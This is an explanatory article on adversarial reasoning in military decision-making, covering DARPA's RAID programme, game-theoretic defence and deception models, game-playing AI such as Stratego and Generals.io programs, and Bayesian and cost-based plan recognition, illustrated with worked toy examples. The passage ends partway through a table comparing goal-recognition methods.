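# Adversarial reasoning beyond game theory: inferring an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions in military decision-making

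## What is adversarial reasoning?

Adversarial reasoning is the use of computers to work out what an enemy perceives, intends and will do next, so that one's own side can counter it. Commanders have always reasoned this way in their heads, but the research field took shape only in the early 2000s, around a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. The field borrows from game theory, artificial intelligence, psychology and control engineering.

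*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes a typical problem. An infantry company has orders to protect four buildings in a city. Its commander has 10 to 30 teams of four soldiers, two to eight armoured vehicles, and support from artillery or attack helicopters. He faces 20 to 40 teams of about three fighters each, armed with assault rifles, machine guns, rocket-propelled grenades and remotely triggered bombs, somewhere in 10 to 30 square kilometres of streets and houses. Some of them start closer to the buildings than his own soldiers. They can attack all four buildings or concentrate on one or two, and he must decide whether to defend all four or give one up to hold the others better. The battle may last two to twelve hours. In DARPA's simulations of it, the commander began with accurate positions for only about a fifth of the enemy.

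By US military convention, Blue is the side doing the reasoning and Red is its enemy. Some of the Blue commander's information is fairly safe from Red's interference, such as his maps, the positions of his own troops and the record of past roadside bombs. His reports on Red are incomplete and often wrong, and Red is trying to make them worse. He has to use all of this to estimate where the Red teams are, including the ones nobody has seen, and then predict where they will go and whom they will shoot at.

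### What the reasoning has to combine

Alexander Kott managed the DARPA programme, and Michael Ownby worked on it with him. In *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, Kott and Ownby (2005) defined adversarial reasoning as computational solutions for determining an adversary's state, intent and actions when one is trying to counter those actions. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) uses "perceptions" instead of "state". This difference matters because Red acts on what it thinks is there. A Red leader who believes that a building is empty may well attack it even if a Blue platoon is inside.

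Adversarial reasoning also involves countering the enemy, not just predicting what it will do. Unlike a storm, which does not change course because of a forecast, Red may change its plan as soon as it guesses what Blue expects.

Kott and Ownby listed six things that adversarial reasoning must combine. The first is Red's own planning, assuming that Red is intelligent and will use its strengths and any openings it finds. The second is Red's perception of Blue's strengths, weaknesses and intentions. The third is Red's tactics, doctrine and training, along with its moral and cultural biases, since two forces with the same weapons may fight quite differently. The fourth is the surroundings, which for the four buildings means the street plan, the weather, the hours left and the civilians in the way. The fifth is supply and wear, because a team that has run out of grenades or lost its radio has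 fewer options. The sixth is how each side's moves affect the other's. If Blue shifts a platoon to the northern building, Red's best target may change, and the platoon may then be in the wrong place.

Adversarial reasoning differs from ordinary forecasting because each side's actions depend on its perception of the other. Elkus (2016), in *Read My Mind*, describes any military decision as a bet on what the enemy will do, which is hard to make without some view of what the enemy believes we will do. Beliefs about another side's beliefs are called nested beliefs, and in principle the nesting can continue indefinitely. Elkus gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who needed to deceive Iran about his true military strength while showing the rest of the world enough of it to deter an American invasion. Interpreting his actions correctly meant asking which audience he had in mind. Elkus doubts that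 more information or more regional experts would prevent such surprises. He thinks much of the difficulty is knowing when to stop adding factors.

### Three themes

Kott and Ownby divided the work into three themes, roughly in the order in which a commander meets them.

Adversarial reasoning starts with recognising the enemy's intent and plans. Blue sees a few Red teams moving and has to infer why. Part of this is called plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal and plan from the actions observed so far. Three teams moving towards the northern building could be starting an assault, or they could be going to block the road that Blue's reinforcements will use.

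The teams could also be in the north because the enemy wants them to be seen. Discovering deception is therefore the second theme. A capable enemy hides its real plan and displays a false one so that the other side chooses badly. A feint, for instance, is a real movement or attack meant to draw attention away from the main effort. Feints are difficult for plan recognition because the observation that the teams are in the north is correct.

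The third theme is forming a strategy. Once Blue has some idea of Red's plan and some protection against being fooled, it must choose its own actions while allowing for Red's response. Its choice also affects the other two themes, because it gives Red something new to perceive and react to.

Researchers had traditionally treated such problems as part of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kott and Ownby argued that game theory was not enough and had to be combined with AI planning (programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal), cognitive modelling (programs that imitate how a person perceives and decides), control theory (the mathematics of steering a system despite disturbances) and machine learning. They complained that researchers in these fields rarely come together.

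### Where the field came from

The idea of modelling an opponent who is also modelling you is older than the DARPA work. In an early account from cognitive science, *Adversarial Problem Solving*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1992) argued that anyone who has to anticipate, understand and counteract an opponent, whether in war, business or a game, needs a model of that opponent that includes the opponent's model of them. He thought that people build such models with ordinary mental tools: deduction, analogy, generalising from cases, and inventing and weighing explanations. His own theory of explanatory coherence holds that people accept the hypotheses that fit best with one another and with the evidence. He said the theory covered only part of how people reason about opponents, but he thought it particularly useful where deception was involved.

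DARPA's interest in the subject was practical. By the early 2000s the military had software that could turn a commander's rough sketch of an operation into a detailed plan, with routes, timings and estimated losses. Kott helped develop one such tool, CADET. Kott and Ownby reported that these programs planned at least as well as a human staff and did so orders of magnitude faster. But a human still had to supply the overall scheme of the battle. The software did not account for fear, bias or error in the people fighting, or for how confusion spreads through a chain of command. It also ignored the possibility that Red had guessed Blue's plan or was lying.

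The Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, was meant to fix this. Ownby and Kott (2006) stated its aim in their title, *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*. The programme was deliberately limited to a narrow problem, infantry fighting guerrilla-like forces in a city, and the four buildings are one example.

While RAID was under way, Kott and the control theorist William McEneaney edited *Adversarial Reasoning* (2006), the book that collected the field's work. Its thirteen chapters follow the three themes, with four on intent and plans, four on deception and five on strategy. The contributors used D-Day and the Battle of Midway as cases for detecting deception, and computer network security for plan recognition. For strategy under poor information, they used Texas Hold'em and Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees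 the other's pieces. The field's proponents expected its methods to be useful outside the military too, in fraud detection, information security, law enforcement, business and computer games.

### Most likely and most dangerous

Military staffs were predicting enemy actions by hand long before there was software for it, and the software uses their terms. The basic unit is the course of action, a plan open to one side, stated as who does what, where and when. Under the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), a manual on studying the enemy and the ground before a fight, a staff also has to say how Red would carry out each one and why. The staff then ranks Red's courses of action from most to least likely and separately identifies the one most dangerous to Blue. If time is short, it must still work out the most likely and the most dangerous.

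The manual illustrates the ranking with a scene based on *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story about tactics in the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer is briefing his commander on a British platoon of 50 men that has to hold a river crossing. The British lieutenant is inexperienced, so he may leave the crossing undefended until the next day. He may also dig in just across the river, fortify the village that overlooks the crossing, or put his men in the riverbed. The last option goes against all British doctrine, and the officer ranks it last, but he keeps it on the list because it would do the most harm to the Boer attack. He asks for scouts to check both the riverbed and the village.

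A commander has to weigh how much harm each enemy action could do as well as how probable it is. Suppose, using invented figures for the four buildings, that Blue's staff sees an 80 percent chance of a raid on one building, in which an unprepared Blue force would suffer 5 casualties, and a 20 percent chance of an assault on all four, in which it would suffer 40. The expected casualties are 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the raid and 0.2 × 40 = 8 for the assault. A commander who planned only for the raid would therefore ignore the larger share of his risk, but he would tie down his whole force against something that will probably not happen if he planned only for the assault.

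The two labels also rest on different kinds of knowledge. Blue needs to know Red's habits, aims and beliefs to judge what Red is likely to do, while the danger of an action depends heavily on Blue's own plan. If the commander leaves the fourth building empty, an attack on it may become the most dangerous thing Red can do, although nothing about Red has changed.

There is a long-running argument about how much to rely on the enemy's most likely course of action. The traditional military alternative, according to an essay released by the CIA, is to reason from enemy "capabilities", meaning the courses of action that are physically open to the enemy and would affect one's own mission. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, described US doctrine this way, with the commander choosing the course that promises the most success given everything the enemy is able to do against him.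 Haywood judged this conservative. The current manual gives more weight to the most likely course. The commander approves a plan optimised against that course and keeps contingencies for the rest, even though the same passage warns that nobody can predict which course Red will choose.

Rector, a US Army major, objected to this habit in a monograph on the Army's planning process. He wrote that staffs often build their plan on one predicted enemy course of action when they should establish what the enemy can do. He also found the procedure circular, because the operations planner wants a prediction of Red before drafting Blue's plan, while the intelligence planner wants Blue's plan before predicting Red. The Army had no standard way of deciding which planner goes first.

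RAID's designers wanted it to predict both Red's most likely action and its most dangerous one, each with a probability. In their summary, game-theoretic reasoning supplied the dangerous moves, while a cognitive model inferred Red's goals and morale from its behaviour. So the choice between game theory and its rivals depends partly on whether one wants to predict what an enemy is most likely to do or the most dangerous thing it could do.

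### Probability and games

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people or programs make each side's decisions. It can be as simple as a staff talking through a plan move by move, or it can involve teams in separate rooms giving orders to simulated troops.

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Take the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, multiply it by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall chance of seeing the evidence at all. Suppose that the Blue commander thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Red's main attack will fall on the northern building. A patrol then spots a Red team heading north. He reckons that he would get such a sighting 80 percent of the time if the north were the real target, and 20 percent of the time if it were not:

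Chance of a northern attack = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20)

= 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent.

One sighting has doubled his estimate, but Red partly controls the 20 percent. If Red tends to send a team north as a feint, the true figure is higher and the sighting should raise his estimate less.

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each player chooses a strategy and the combination of choices determines each player's payoff, a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, which may include choosing at random with set probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Battles are often close to zero-sum, but not exactly. In RAID's wargames, the two sides' scores were not exact opposites because Blue's included harm to civilians, while Red's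 depended on delaying Blue and causing Blue casualties.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each chooses among the three shapes at random with equal probability, because a player who switches to any other strategy will still break even on average. Equilibrium offers a way out of Rector's circle because it settles both sides' choices together, so neither planner has to go first.

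Real opponents seldom play so evenly. An opponent model is an explicit estimate of how a particular enemy chooses, which Blue uses instead of assuming that the enemy plays optimally. Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A player who always throws paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter on average. That is better than breaking even, at least until the opponent notices the pattern.

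## What can game theory say about an enemy, and what does it leave out?

A commander who plans around a prediction of the enemy takes the same gamble as a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws paper. Whether the gamble is good depends on the numbers, and a game with two sites and one guard force is small enough to work out in full.

### Two sites, one guard

Blue holds two sites, A and B, but has only enough troops to guard one. Red attacks one site, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The game is zero-sum, and Blue loses nothing if Red attacks the guarded site, 4 if Red attacks an unguarded A, and 1 if Red attacks an unguarded B.

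| Blue's loss | Blue guards A | Blue guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks A | 0 | 4 |
| Red attacks B | 1 | 0 |

Guarding A every time looks sensible because A is worth more, but Red will soon learn to attack B. Guarding B every time is worse. Blue does better to choose at random. If it guards A with probability p, its expected loss is:

4 × (1 − p) if Red attacks A

1 × p if Red attacks B

Raising p lowers the loss at A and raises the loss at B, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when 4 − 4p = p, or p = 0.8, so Blue should guard A 80 percent of the time. Blue's expected loss is then 0.8 whether Red attacks A (4 × 0.2), attacks B (1 × 0.8), or mixes the two.

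The same method gives Red's strategy. If Red attacks A with probability q, its expected gain is 1 − q when Blue guards A and 4q when Blue guards B. These are equal at q = 0.2. Red therefore attacks the more valuable site only one time in five, because Blue is usually there. The two strategies together form an equilibrium.

Game theorists call Blue's strategy minimax because it minimizes Blue's maximum expected loss. To follow it, Blue's commander could draw a card each night from a pack of ten, eight marked A and two marked B. Even if Red knew what was in the pack, it could do no more harm on average without seeing the card drawn. Blue does not need to know Red's habits, training or mood. The guarantee covers only the average loss, and on any particular night Blue loses 0, 1 or 4.

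### What a prediction gains and what it risks

Suppose Blue discovers that Red attacks A half the time. This is a mistake, but Blue gains nothing from it by keeping its 80–20 mix, and still loses 0.8 on average. If Blue instead always guards A, it loses only when Red attacks B, and its expected loss falls to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But if Red notices and attacks only B, Blue loses 1 every time.

Acting on the opponent model reduces Blue's loss by 0.3 if the model is right and increases it by 0.2 if Red has switched. If those are the only two possibilities, Blue should act on the model when it is more than 40 percent sure that Red is keeping to its habit. Blue can also act on the model halfway, by guarding A 90 percent of the time. That would reduce its loss to 0.65 against the habitual Red, and the loss would be at most 0.9 whatever Red did.

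Other predictions are much more dangerous to act on. Suppose Blue's intelligence staff believes that Red attacks A only one time in ten. The best reply is to guard B every time, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, half the guaranteed 0.8. But if Red switched to A, Blue would lose 4 per attack. Blue would be risking an extra loss of 3.2 to reduce its expected loss by 0.4. A patient Red might even raid B for a few weeks to draw the guard away from A.

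Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, warned that methods of exploiting an opponent may themselves be exploitable. They added that it can be better to wait before using a weakness, since using it tells the opponent that you have found it. They also noticed that researchers in this field often measure how accurately a model predicts, but much less often whether acting on its predictions improves results. In the two-site game, for example, a forecast that Red will attack B 90 percent of the time could be accurate for months and then lead to the worst possible loss.

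*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces opponent models back to the beginnings of game theory, and in particular to "fictitious play", which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts what the other has done and plays the best reply to that record. Here, Blue would guard A whenever more than a fifth of Red's past attacks had been on A, and Red would attack A whenever Blue had guarded it less than four fifths of the time. If both sides keep this up, their records settle towards the equilibrium, in which Red attacks A 20 percent of the time and Blue guards it 80 percent of the time.

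### Deception between rational players

Kott and Ownby complained that planning software took no account of an enemy who lies. Game theory can account for such an enemy, and it can do so without assuming that deception works on human weaknesses. In *Application and Value of Deception*, a chapter of Kott and McEneaney's book, the control theorist João Hespanha (2006) showed that deception can be the best strategy even when both players are perfectly rational and each knows that the other is.

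In his game, an attacker chooses between two equally valuable targets, and a defender divides three units between them. The attacker's loss rises with the number of units it meets, from 0 for none to 1 for all three. In this example, the loss is 0.5 for one unit and 0.8 for two (these figures, and the detection rates below, are invented). If neither side has information about the other, the defender should put two units at one target and one at the other, choosing at random which gets two. The attacker can then do no better than toss a coin, and its expected loss is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65.

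Hespanha then let the defender leave one unit uncamouflaged. If the attacker sees only what the defender chooses to show, the sighting is useless to the attacker, who can ignore it and toss the coin as before. The defender also gains nothing by showing the unit.

Suppose the attacker also has imperfect sensors, which detect a hidden pair of units 60 percent of the time, an exposed single unit 80 percent and a hidden single unit 40 percent. The defender's best strategy is to expose the lone unit at the weaker target half the time. The sensors then report that target as defended 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent of the time, the same rate as for the stronger target, so the attacker can't tell from the readings which target is weaker. Its best reply is to ignore the sensors, and the payoff is 0.65, the same as without them.

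Better sensors change the result. If they find a hidden pair 90 percent of the time, they detect units at the stronger target more often than at the weaker one, even when the defender always exposes the lone unit. The defender still bluffs, because bluffing makes it harder for the attacker to tell the targets apart. Although the attacker knows about the bluff, it should now go wherever its sensors detect nothing, and its expected cost falls slightly, to 0.635. Bluffing also requires the defender to split its force. Where two units are too few to protect a target properly, Hespanha found that the defender does better to bluff less, and sometimes not at all.

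The attacker's half of the solution protects against deception by specifying when to believe a sighting and when to ignore it. Hespanha considered this a key contribution of game theory to adversarial reasoning. It counters the claim that game theory cannot deal with deception. But the solution depends on the detection rates, and the attacker may not know that they have changed if the defender improves its camouflage.

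### Beating experts without studying them

Hespanha chose games simple enough to solve with algebra. Real contests are far too large for that. For a long time this was the best practical argument against game theory, but it has become much weaker.

In 2015, a group that included Neil Burch published a solution to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University and his student Noam Brown, later beat top professionals at the version with unlimited bets. These programs searched for strategies close to equilibrium, so they did not need a model of the opponent's psychology.

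Stratego was much harder than poker. It is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives it 10^535 possible states, compared with 10^164 for Texas hold'em. The amount of hidden information mattered more. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the methods that worked in poker need more computation as hidden information grows. A hold'em opponent can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego opponent can have more than 10^33 arrangements of pieces.

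In 2022 a program called DeepNash got round this by learning an approximate equilibrium from games against itself, without searching during play. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it played at the level of human experts. The best humans were still better than DeepNash, which reached third place on Gravon, an online games platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

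They no longer are. Sokota and colleagues built a program, Ataraxos, that learned strategy from scratch by playing itself. When information is hidden, this kind of training tends to cycle between strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To reduce the cycling, they discouraged extreme strategies, strongly early in training, when the program made large changes to its play, and less later, when the changes were small. A separate network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses that network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement, and adjusts its strategy for that one decision.

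Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else. They played 20 games over three weeks. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, and he earned a bonus for each win or draw. He won once, drew four times and lost 15. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played the program 40 times and won twice. The system cost a few thousand dollars to train.

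Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar for a game with some of the features of a moving battle. In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time and see only the squares next to their own, so a player can feint at one flank or send an army around unseen. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. The program tracks these totals over time, which helps it infer whether an unseen opponent is expanding or massing for an attack. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

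This is the strongest evidence for the game-theoretic side. The programs beat experts who bluff professionally or in competition for titles, and did so without information about any individual opponent. None of the Stratego or Generals.io results comes with a proof like the one for the two-site game, because the programs only approximate an equilibrium. The best evidence that their play is hard to exploit is that very good players tried and mostly failed.

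Ataraxos did have a model of its opponent, though. Its estimates of hidden pieces come from its own games, so they in effect rest on the assumption that the other side deploys and moves roughly as Ataraxos would. That assumption worked against champions, who have the same goal and play by the same rules. It is riskier with a guerrilla leader, who may have different goals and follow different rules.

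Burch told Card Player that researchers like games because the rules are clear and the scoring makes it easy to tell who is doing better. Sokota and colleagues describe a similar limit for their approach, which they say makes practical AI attainable for many problems where somebody can build a fast and accurate simulator.

Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, in 2018 to apply what he had learned from Libratus to military strategy, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave it a $10 million contract, as Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reported. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced a military version of the test, a "Mindgame" tournament in which service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against the company's program. The wargames involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to Harper's *Military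 service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (2026). The Marine Corps says the program uses computational game theory to generate and adapt courses of action, without a fixed script. The players also get a language model that reviews their past games with them and suggests improvements.

The tournament's software, Command Professional Edition, can simulate engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards, according to the vendor's description on Marine Corps University's website. It is much closer to war than Stratego is. Play was scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so the tournament provides no evidence yet for either side. It may show whether players who face the program repeatedly start to find its weaknesses, which Niemeijer could not do. Even a clear win for the program would not show that the simulation includes what matters in a real fight.

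### The case for going further

Kott and Ownby argued in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that real battles are immense in scale and require answers in almost real time. They added that culture, doctrine and psychology can lead an enemy away from its theoretically best move. Nashed and Zilberstein gave further reasons for modelling opponents, including payoffs that nobody can write down and games with more than one equilibrium. Some of these objections apply to game theory itself, and others only to its textbook models.

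Scale was the strongest of them when Kott and Ownby were writing, but the Stratego and Generals.io results show that size and hidden information are no longer prohibitive in themselves. The methods behind these results still need a very fast simulator. Straka and colleagues' version of Generals.io can run more than 40 million turns a second, and no one has a simulator of street fighting that is both that fast and known to be accurate. Scale is also a problem for opponent models, because a weaker enemy can be harder to calculate against than a perfect one. Nashed and Zilberstein cite a proof that finding the best strategy against an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead is NP-hard in nearly all games with hidden information, so the known exact methods become impractically slow as the game grows.

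Not knowing an enemy's payoffs is a problem only for the simplest models. In 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi introduced games of incomplete information, which treat an enemy with unknown aims as one of several possible types, each with its own payoffs and probability. Each side knows its own type and must choose a strategy that does well against the range of types the other might be.

Suppose Red is either an opportunist, who values the two sites as in the table, or a zealot, who always attacks B. If Blue puts the chance of a zealot at 30 percent, it should still guard A 80 percent of the time. The opportunist makes up for the zealot by attacking A about 29 percent of the time instead of 20, so Blue's expected loss remains 0.8. Blue's best strategy changes only when the chance of a zealot passes 80 percent. Beyond that point, A is attacked less than 20 percent of the time even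 if the opportunist always attacks it, so Blue should guard B every time. When the chance of a zealot is 90 percent, Blue's expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Game theory can handle an enemy whose aims are private, and it can show how strong Blue's doubt about those aims must be before Blue should change its plan. But Harsanyi's method requires someone to list the possible types and give each a probability, and in the standard version both sides start from the same probabilities. Opposing armies often start from different ones, and one of them may be mistaken about what game it is playing.

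Open-ended actions are a more serious difficulty. The 0.8 guarantee covers only attacks on A and B. If Blue also depends on a bridge worth 3 that nobody put in the table, Red can inflict a loss of 3 however Blue divides its time between A and B. Such omissions can arise in a city, where, as *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* points out, fighters build barricades and knock holes in walls, so the routes open to each side change during the battle. Game theory has no general way to supply a move the modeller has not thought of, and neither do its rivals. A program that recognises plans by matching them against a library will miss a plan that is not in the library, and one that learns from past attacks will have trouble with a new kind.

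Another objection, that game theory assumes a rational enemy, applies when Blue uses it to predict Red but not when Blue uses it to protect the two sites. Blue's minimax strategy loses 0.8 on average however Red chooses its target, so the guarantee does not depend on Red being rational. But the equilibrium has Red attacking A 20 percent of the time, and the Red in the example attacked it half the time. Kott and Ownby are right that the enemy's best move and its likely move can differ, and by ignoring the difference Blue loses 0.8 on average instead of 0.5. Albrecht and Stone describe the same finding in computer chess, where knowing a real player's limitations could bring better results than playing against an imaginary perfect one.

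Even this objection applies mainly to the simplest models, because game theorists have built versions in which players make errors. Hespanha discussed a player who can see only a certain number of moves ahead. An opponent who sees further can offer something that looks good within that horizon but does harm beyond it. Human players used to beat early chess computers this way. But the theory cannot supply a particular enemy's horizon, habits or fears, which have to be learned by observing him.

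### Why the guarantee does not carry over to most wars

So far Red has gained exactly what Blue lost, but this is seldom true in war. Both sides may want to avoid a massacre of civilians, the entry of a third country or the destruction of the city they are fighting over. They may also value the same objective quite differently.

Suppose Blue's losses stay the same, but Red gains only 1 from hitting an unguarded A and 4 from hitting an unguarded B, perhaps because B is a television tower and Red wants publicity. In equilibrium, Blue now guards A only 20 percent of the time, which gives Red the same expected gain at both sites (1 × 0.8 at A and 4 × 0.2 at B). Red still attacks A 20 percent of the time, and Blue's expected loss is still 0.8, but Blue's strategy no longer guarantees that figure regardless of what Red does. If Red attacks A, because it blundered or because Blue misjudged what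 it wanted, Blue loses 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 on average.

Blue can restore its guarantee by returning to the 80–20 mix, which depends only on Blue's own losses. The safe strategy and the equilibrium strategy are the same in a zero-sum game, but in other games they can differ, and then a commander has to choose between them.

Playing safe can also greatly increase a player's losses when the two sides' interests overlap. Suppose the example also includes a dam. If Red blew it up while it was unguarded, Blue would lose 10, but the water would also flood Red's own base. A minimax Blue has to allow for this attack anyway, since minimax takes no account of what Red would suffer. By the same calculation as before, Blue should guard the dam about 71 percent of the time, A about 29 percent and B never. Its worst expected loss is then 0.71 × 4, or about 2.9, and a sane Red can inflict it just by attacking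 A. Blue's expected loss would have been 0.8 if it had trusted Red not to flood its own base. Hespanha called worst-case policies very conservative because they protect a player even against moves that would hurt the opponent too. The traditional doctrine of planning against everything the enemy is able to do has the same weakness.

Blue can leave the dam unguarded only if it has a belief about Red's aims. Even a simple belief of this kind is an opponent model, and it could be wrong.

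Multiple equilibria also become a problem when the two sides share some interests. In a zero-sum game they are harmless, because all equilibria have the same value and a Blue strategy from one works just as well against a Red strategy from another. But suppose neither side wants a fight this week, and their patrols can avoid each other by treating either the river or the road as the boundary. Both arrangements are equilibria. If Blue patrols up to the river while Red patrols up to the road, however, they may meet in between and fight.

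The game-playing programs' results help little here. Stratego and two-player Generals.io are strictly competitive. Sokota and colleagues also did well at Hanabi, a card game in which all players are on the same side, and at *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two. None of these games has opponents who would both like to avoid the same disaster. Generals.io also has a free-for-all version, but Straka and colleagues left learning in it for future work.

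Nashed and Zilberstein concluded that a player in a game with several incompatible equilibria needs an opponent model to tell which one applies. The payoffs don't favour the river over the road, so Blue has to find out where Red's patrols have been turning back.

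## How can an enemy's plan be inferred from its moves?

The places where Red's patrols turn back are evidence about Red's plan. The commander at the four buildings applied Bayes' rule to similar evidence when his patrol saw a team heading north, but he had to guess how likely the sighting was in each case. Research on plan recognition is mostly about how to calculate that likelihood.

Blue first lists the goals Red might have and gives each one a prior, its probability before the new evidence. For each goal, Blue then estimates a likelihood, the chance that a Red force with that goal would have made the moves Blue has seen. Bayes' rule combines the priors and likelihoods into updated probabilities, called posteriors, which Blue uses to rerank the goals. This method cannot identify a goal that Blue left off the list, because that goal has no prior to update.

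### Matching moves against a library

The traditional approach uses a plan library, a collection of plans an agent might follow, each broken into steps. An entry for a raid on one of the four buildings might consist of watching the building, moving weapons into a nearby house, cutting off the relief road and attacking. Red could cut the road with a bomb or a machine-gun team, so the entry would list both. If Blue has seen weapons go into a house and found a bomb on the road, the program looks for every plan that includes both steps and allows them in that order.

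Albrecht and Stone's survey traces plan recognition to Kautz and Allen, who in 1986 treated it as the logical problem of finding the top-level plans that cover all the observed actions. Charniak and Goldman added probabilities in 1993. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka later ranked the possible plans by how each would affect the observer, much as a military staff identifies the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as its most likely one.

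Plan libraries are tedious to write and usually incomplete. The number of possible explanations can also grow exponentially as plans become more complex. Even a correct match may not reveal the enemy's next move, because many plans only partly fix the order of their steps. Plans can also serve two goals at once. A single roadblock could support attacks on two of the buildings, but a library with a separate entry for each attack does not show how to combine them.

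### Planning in the enemy's place

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaces the library with a planning program. Blue describes the actions open to Red and how much effort each takes. The program then runs twice for each possible goal. One run finds the plan that reaches the goal with the least effort while including the observed moves, and the other finds the least-effort plan that avoids them. If avoiding the moves would have taken much more effort, they are good evidence for that goal.

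They assume that Red is more likely to choose a cheap plan than an expensive one, with the probability of a plan falling exponentially as its cost rises. This leads to the formula:

P(observations given goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Here Δ is the cost of reaching the goal with the observed moves minus the cost of reaching it without them, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The positive number β sets how strongly Blue expects Red to avoid extra cost.

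Suppose a Red column takes the north road. It could be heading for a bridge, a depot or a town, and Blue considers all three equally likely. Δ is measured in hours of travel, and β is 1. Any other route to the bridge would take four hours longer, so its Δ is −4. The depot is equally far by the north road or another route, so its Δ is 0. The north road adds an hour to the trip to the town, so its Δ is +1.

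| Goal | Δ | Chance of taking the north road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −4 | 98% | 56% |
| Depot | 0 | 50% | 29% |
| Town | +1 | 27% | 15% |

Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the posterior probabilities. For the bridge, this is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50 + 0.27), or about 56 percent.

A column bound for the town can produce this same wrong answer with a detour that adds only one hour. If it had avoided the north road, the same calculation would have ranked the town first, at 59 percent. The deception works even better against an observer who is sure that Red is efficient. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, explain that a β above 1 penalises even slight deviations from the best route, while a β below 1 reflects doubt about Red's rationality. After the detour, the town's posterior is only 3 percent with β at 3 and 26 percent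 with β at 0.25, but at the lower value Blue also learns little from a column that isn't trying to deceive it.

The formula can cope with ordinary inefficiency. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 version kept only the goals for which the observed moves were part of an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. Their 2010 paper gives an example in which an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. The 2009 method would have rejected all six, whereas the 2010 method favours three goals early in the walk and two midway, and the true goal stands out only after the eleventh step.

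Ramírez and Geffner compare only the best plan that includes the observed moves and the best plan that does not, ignoring how many plans of each kind exist. If four equally short routes led to the depot and only one used the north road, a column heading for the depot should take that road about a quarter of the time. Their formula would still put that probability at 50 percent. Using 25 percent instead would cut the depot's posterior probability from 29 to 17 percent.

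The calculation can also be slow. In one of their tests, the program had to work out which of 20 words an agent was spelling with lettered blocks after seeing half of its moves. With a planner that found the true lowest costs, the program always had the right word among its top-ranked choices, but it took about 24 minutes per problem. With a faster planner that approximated the costs, it took less than a minute and succeeded 54 percent of the time.

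Masters and Sardina found a faster method for movement on a known map. They subtract the cost of the best route overall, which Blue can calculate in advance, and this takes less than half the time. They also showed that the ranking of destinations depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. An airport could therefore calculate beforehand which gate a person at any given spot is probably heading for, but a suspicious loop through the terminal would not affect the ranking.

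The shortcut gives a different answer when the observed moves are part of the best route. Masters and Sardina considered this exception unimportant because real movement is seldom perfectly efficient. In the north-road example, however, the shortcut gives both the bridge and the depot 39 percent. The road is on a best route to each, and the shortcut does not account for the fact that only the depot had a good alternative route.

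### How much a few sightings reveal

Most experiments hide part of an agent's plan and ask a program to name the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compared several language models with a leading method based on landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a given goal must include. For example, if Red cannot reach the northern building without crossing a canal, crossing the canal is a landmark. The method ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. The test problems had about 14 possible goals on average, and the table shows how often the true goal was among those the program ranked highest.

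| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
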